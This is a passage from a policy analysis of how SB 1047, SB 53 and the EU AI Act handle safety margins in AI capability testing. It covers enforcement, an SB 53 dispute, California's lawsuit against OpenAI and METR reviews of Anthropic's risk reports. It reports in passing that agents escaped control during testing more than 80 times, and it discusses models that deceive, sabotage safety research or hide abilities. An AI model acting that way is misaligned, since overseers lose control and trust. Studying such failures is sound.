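Under the 5 June text of SB 1047, this copy was a derivative of the original model, because the fine-tuning used far less than 25% of the original computing power. *thoughts on sb 1047* had asked what would stop a company from training an existing model for ten times as long and calling the result a derivative, and the 25% limit answered that question. For a small fine-tune like this one, the main duties stayed with the original developer. It should have had reasonable safeguards against dangerous derivatives before release, and its own records would have made it hard to claim that a gain of this size was a surprise. Until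 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection closed a loophole in the definition in June, a developer could also have copied its own model to other machines and argued that the copy was an exempt derivative.

Under SB 1047 as passed, the copy probably would not have counted as a derivative, because the fine-tuning cost less than $10 million. A court would still have asked whether the developer took reasonable care before publishing the weights, and the 62.9% forecast would have been strong evidence that it had not. The developer would also have had to re-evaluate its safeguards every year, though it could not have added new ones to copies already downloaded.

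SB 53 requires almost nothing at this point. The outsider is not a frontier developer, and the original developer has not deployed a new model. A high test score without any harm is not a critical safety incident, so neither has to report it. If the developer's framework promises a 15-point buffer, this changes only if the promise covers copies modified by other people. The developer can leave its old transparency report online, but it could mislead the public if it repeats that the model is below the threshold after learning about the 63% result.

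Under the EU code, the signatory must update its Model Report within a reasonable time of learning about the copy. The new score is 13 points above the elicited score of 50%, so a condition that allowed only 5.1 points of later gains no longer holds. The signatory has to repeat its assessment and may have to withdraw the version on its own servers, but it cannot recall the published weights. If it had offered fine-tuning only through its own service, it could have screened the outsider's training data and shut down the modified model.

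### The results side by side

All scores in the table are invented. The last column assumes that the developer published the weights.

| Text | Deciding figure | What the developer must do next | What it may still do | What it must write down | After the outsider's fine-tune |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, 5 June 2024 | 62.9%, plus a reasonable margin; exemption probably fails | Follow the full safety rules and add reasonable safeguards | Release the model if no unreasonable risk remains | Passing result and margin before training; certificates with test results | Original developer remains responsible for safeguards against dangerous derivatives |
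| SB 1047 as passed | No fixed figure; later gains count towards the risk | Assess the risk and take reasonable care over safeguards | Release the model if no unreasonable risk remains | Protocol, test records and a statement on whether the protocol may fall short | Court could ask whether the developer was careful before release |
| SB 53, no margin in the framework | 44% against 60% | Publish a transparency report | Release without added safeguards | Summary of the assessment and result | No new report |
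| SB 53, 15-point buffer | 44% or 48.9% against 45%, depending on the promise | Publish a transparency report; add safeguards first if the upper end counts | Release at once if the raw score counts | Same summary, plus the steps taken to keep the promise | No new report; the buffer applies only if the promise covers modified copies |
| EU code | 62.9% against 60%, if the signatory uses the upper end | Add mitigations or restrict access, then reassess | Release the model if mitigations make the risk acceptable | Elicitation, results, margin and the conditions that would undermine the decision | Update the Model Report and repeat the assessment |

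## Who can find that a margin was too small, and on what evidence

If a model scores 44% at release and 63% after a cheap fine-tune, the developer's margin was too small, but that doesn't prove the developer was careless. A margin set at 95% confidence should fail about 1 time in 20. If failures are independent, a developer that releases 20 models with such margins has a 64% chance of at least one failure.

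A longer record is stronger evidence. Suppose a developer was 95% confident that each of 10 models would stay below a threshold, and 4 of them later crossed it. If that confidence had been justified, the chance of four or more failures would be about 1 in 1,000. An investigator would need the developer's forecasts, test records and retests to show this, and most of these are in company files.

### Audits and lawsuits under SB 1047

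Under the version of SB 1047 that the California Legislature passed, an independent auditor would have read those files every year, whether or not anything had gone wrong. From January 2026, a developer would have had to hire the auditor and give it whatever unredacted material it needed. The auditor would have had to report any breaches and assess the company's internal controls. The developer would have published the audit report with redactions, and the Attorney General could have asked for the full report and the full safety protocol.

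The protocol also had to state its requirements objectively, in enough detail for an outsider to "readily ascertain" whether the developer had followed them. An auditor could therefore have objected to a promise to "consider uncertainty" as too vague. Leaving out a margin was not in itself a breach, but an auditor could have reported a testing procedure that ignored later modifications.

To win in court, the Attorney General would have had to prove that the developer had not taken reasonable care, or that it had released a model despite an unreasonable risk. The state's experts could have used the developer's records to repeat its tests. If they had also fine-tuned the model and got a much higher score, the two sides would have argued over whether a careful developer would have tried the same thing.

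The main penalty was capped at 10% of the model's computing cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones, so the developer in the worked example could have owed up to $45 million for a second violation. The Attorney General could also have sought damages.

Developers also had to report safety incidents within 72 hours, even if nobody was hurt. An incident counted if it demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, for example because a model acted without a user's request or because important technical controls failed. The state could have learned from such reports that a developer had relied too heavily on its safeguards.

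### What the Attorney General must prove under SB 53

The Attorney General can seek penalties under SB 53 on four grounds: a missing or inadequate document, a false or misleading statement, an unreported incident, or a failure to follow the developer's own framework. A margin that was too small is not one of them. A developer that promised a 15-point margin and kept to it has complied, even if it needed 19 points.

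The act bans every frontier developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It also bans large developers from misleading the public about whether they are following their frameworks. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so a smaller one that breaks the first ban faces no penalty under the act.

Suppose the developer in the worked example announces that its model is "comfortably below" the danger level, despite its own forecast of 62.9%. The good-faith defence applies only if the developer was sincere and the statement was reasonable under the circumstances. An executive who had never seen the forecast might have been sincere, but it would be hard to call it reasonable to publish the claim without asking the testers. The ban does not cover a developer that says nothing about its margin.

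Under SB 53, the Attorney General also starts with less evidence than SB 1047 would have provided. SB 53 does not require developers to hire an auditor, to keep test records that outsiders could use to repeat a test, or to give the state unredacted frameworks on request. The Attorney General would need a subpoena or a lawsuit to get the redacted text.

Employees may be the best source of evidence. The act protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, and these should include the people who run the tests. They can tell the Attorney General about a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also give them an anonymous internal channel. If an employee sues for retaliation and shows that the disclosure contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing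 evidence that it would have acted the same way without the disclosure.

This works well when a company breaks a promise. A tester who knows that the company applied a 10-point margin instead of the promised 15 has a violation to report. If the framework promised no margin, the tester would need reason to believe that the missing margin had created a specific and substantial danger. That is much harder to judge when the model has only become more likely to cross a threshold.

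### The first alleged breach

An early public dispute over SB 53 was about how a developer should treat an ability it could not measure well. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without safeguards it had promised in its framework (Nolan, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, February 2026).

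OpenAI treated the model as "High" in cybersecurity because it could not rule out that the model reached that threshold, though it had no definitive evidence of this. It therefore applied the matching cybersecurity safeguards. According to the Midas Project, the framework also required protections against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities, and OpenAI did not appear to have put these in place.

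OpenAI replied that the extra protections applied only if a model combined high cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in proxy tests, and that its internal experts agreed. The company admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy.

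OpenAI therefore placed the model above the hacking threshold because it was unsure about the model's hacking ability, but kept it below the autonomy threshold because it lacked proof of autonomy. The Midas Project objected that OpenAI could not show that the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier and less advanced model had already led benchmarks for autonomous work. The proxy tests would have been a much weaker defence if the framework had required OpenAI to rule out autonomy.

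OpenAI explained its reading in the safety report released with the model. This may not help it much in court, because SB 53 binds a developer to its framework, and the safety report is separate. Calvin, who had worked on SB 1047 and was by then general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, thought the framework was clear.

Nolan reported that the Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation. In the autumn, the office said it was monitoring the AI industry's compliance with Californian laws more broadly (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

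### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. He sued under California's public nuisance law and its Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that he is seeking $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, while the maximum under SB 53 is $1 million per violation. But Bonta is also asking the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged violations, remedies that SB 53 does not provide.

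The case shows how hard it can be to get evidence from a developer, even with a subpoena. According to the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* from the California Attorney General's Office, OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. Attorney General Bonta alleges that the company acknowledged losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents.

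These are allegations, and OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesperson told Boone that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and worked constructively with the Attorney General (*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). He added that every major AI lab had identified the same challenge.

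Hugging Face noticed the attack and told OpenAI about it. But a margin that is too small harms nobody until someone uses the ability that the test missed, so people outside the company may have no reason to complain. OpenAI's proposal for strengthening SB 53 would not change that. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that the company wants the law to require developers to monitor for serious incidents while they train and evaluate models. This would produce more evidence of failed safeguards, but not of how a developer chose its margin.

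Private groups are also using the Unfair Competition Law. In November, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, seeking court orders through the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). Only the Attorney General can recover SB 53's penalties, but the act leaves open whether a private plaintiff could treat a developer's breach of its framework as an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law.

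### Federal efforts to override state law

SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts (overrides) it. In November 2025, opponents of state AI laws sought a pre-emption provision in the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. Bonta joined a coalition of 36 state attorneys general against it (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up*, 2025). A year later, SB 53 was still in force and Newsom was preparing to add to it.

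Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* reports that companies were beginning to adopt a self-regulatory safety framework from President Donald Trump in October 2026. Such a framework cannot override a state statute by itself. If Congress overrode SB 53, a promised margin could stop being enforceable under that law. The wording of the override would determine whether the Attorney General could still sue under general laws, such as the unfair competition law.

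### The EU's AI Office

The European Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, as planned. Through its AI Office, the Commission can demand documents under Article 91 of the AI Act, evaluate a model under Article 92, require corrective measures under Article 93 and impose fines under Article 101. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) lists these powers and new channels for complaints from the public and for whistleblowers who work with AI providers.

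The AI Office's power to evaluate models matters most for margins. If a signatory claims that capable users could not push its model's test score past 55%, the Office can try to do so itself. The Office also starts with more information than California's Attorney General, because signatories must give it unredacted Model Reports that explain their margins.

The Commission fines companies for breaking the Act, not the code, so a weak margin is not automatically a breach of the law. If a signatory left out its margin, the Commission would still have to show that the company had failed in its duties under Article 55. The missing margin would be strong evidence of that, since the company had agreed that an adequate assessment includes one.

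Following the code does not rule out a fine either. The code states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the AI Act. The Act reserves the formal presumption of conformity for European harmonised standards, which are technical standards that EU bodies adopt to support a law. A signatory could therefore document a 10-point margin in full and still face a finding that the margin was too small for the risk.

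Providers that have not signed the code, such as Meta, have the same duties under Article 55. The AI Office has no Model Report from them, so it must request the evidence. It could argue that an assessment without any allowance for error is inadequate, but it could not cite a commitment to keep a margin, because these providers never made one.

The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Under Article 101, the higher figure applies, and the Commission must find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. The developer in the worked example, with $2 billion in revenue, could be fined up to $60 million. The Commission can also fine a provider that refuses access to a model or supplies misleading information, so hiding a poor test result could itself lead to a fine.

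The Commission has started to use these powers, though its publicly known steps have been requests for information. The first, in August, was titled "Simple request for information", which Mätzler considers misleading about how much work it involved. In September, a spokesman said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had not publicly raised a recall in connection with specific incidents before.

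Staffing may limit how many margins the Commission can check. Its evaluation unit had 36 people just before the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Thorough elicitation on one model can take a skilled team weeks, and the unit has to cover several companies that each release several models a year. The unit also depends on timely reports. According to 高, Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post.

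### What METR could establish about Anthropic's models

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show what an expert outsider can check when a company cooperates. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, using its own time horizon measurements and early results from unreleased tests. Anthropic also gave METR a nonpublic version of the report. In May, METR (2026) published an original and an updated review of Anthropic's case on automated research, and expected the company to revise its public report in line with the update.

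METR's review of October 2026 dealt with misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. Anthropic had argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It gave less weight to the company's safeguards and alignment training.

That reasoning depends on a gap between what the models can do and what would be dangerous, so it gets weaker as models improve. METR was not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk, and it called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". An outside reviewer could therefore agree with a developer's conclusion and still find that the evidence did not establish it. But a regulator could not prove that a margin was too small just by showing that the evidence of safety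 was weak.

Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public report changed part of METR's judgement, leading it to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A reader with only the public version would probably have trusted those safeguards too much. Under SB 53, California's Attorney General is in a similar position to that reader until a subpoena succeeds.

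### Which failures each regime can catch

| Failure | SB 1047 as passed | SB 53 | EU code and AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | Only if leaving it out was careless or created an unreasonable risk | Only if the framework promised one | Yes, for signatories; others must defend their assessment under Article 55 |
| Unexplained margin | Partly, because an auditor could object to a vague protocol | No | Yes, because the Model Report must give details |
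| Broken promise | Yes, because the developer had to follow its protocol as written | Yes, if the promise is precise | Yes, if it also shows a breach of the Act |
| Margin too small | Only if the developer was careless or the risk was unreasonable | No, unless the developer misled the public about it | Possible, but neither text sets a size or confidence level |

SB 53 is strongest when a developer breaks its own commitments, because the Attorney General only has to prove that the developer didn't follow its own framework, not that the model was dangerous. The EU has the best chance of finding that a margin was too small, because the AI Office can test the model itself and order changes without waiting for harm.

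The AI Office could also collect records that help distinguish bad luck from overconfidence. Each six-monthly update to a Model Report shows how adequate the last margin was, so ten companies would provide about ten comparisons every six months. The office would first have to ask the companies how confident they were in each margin.
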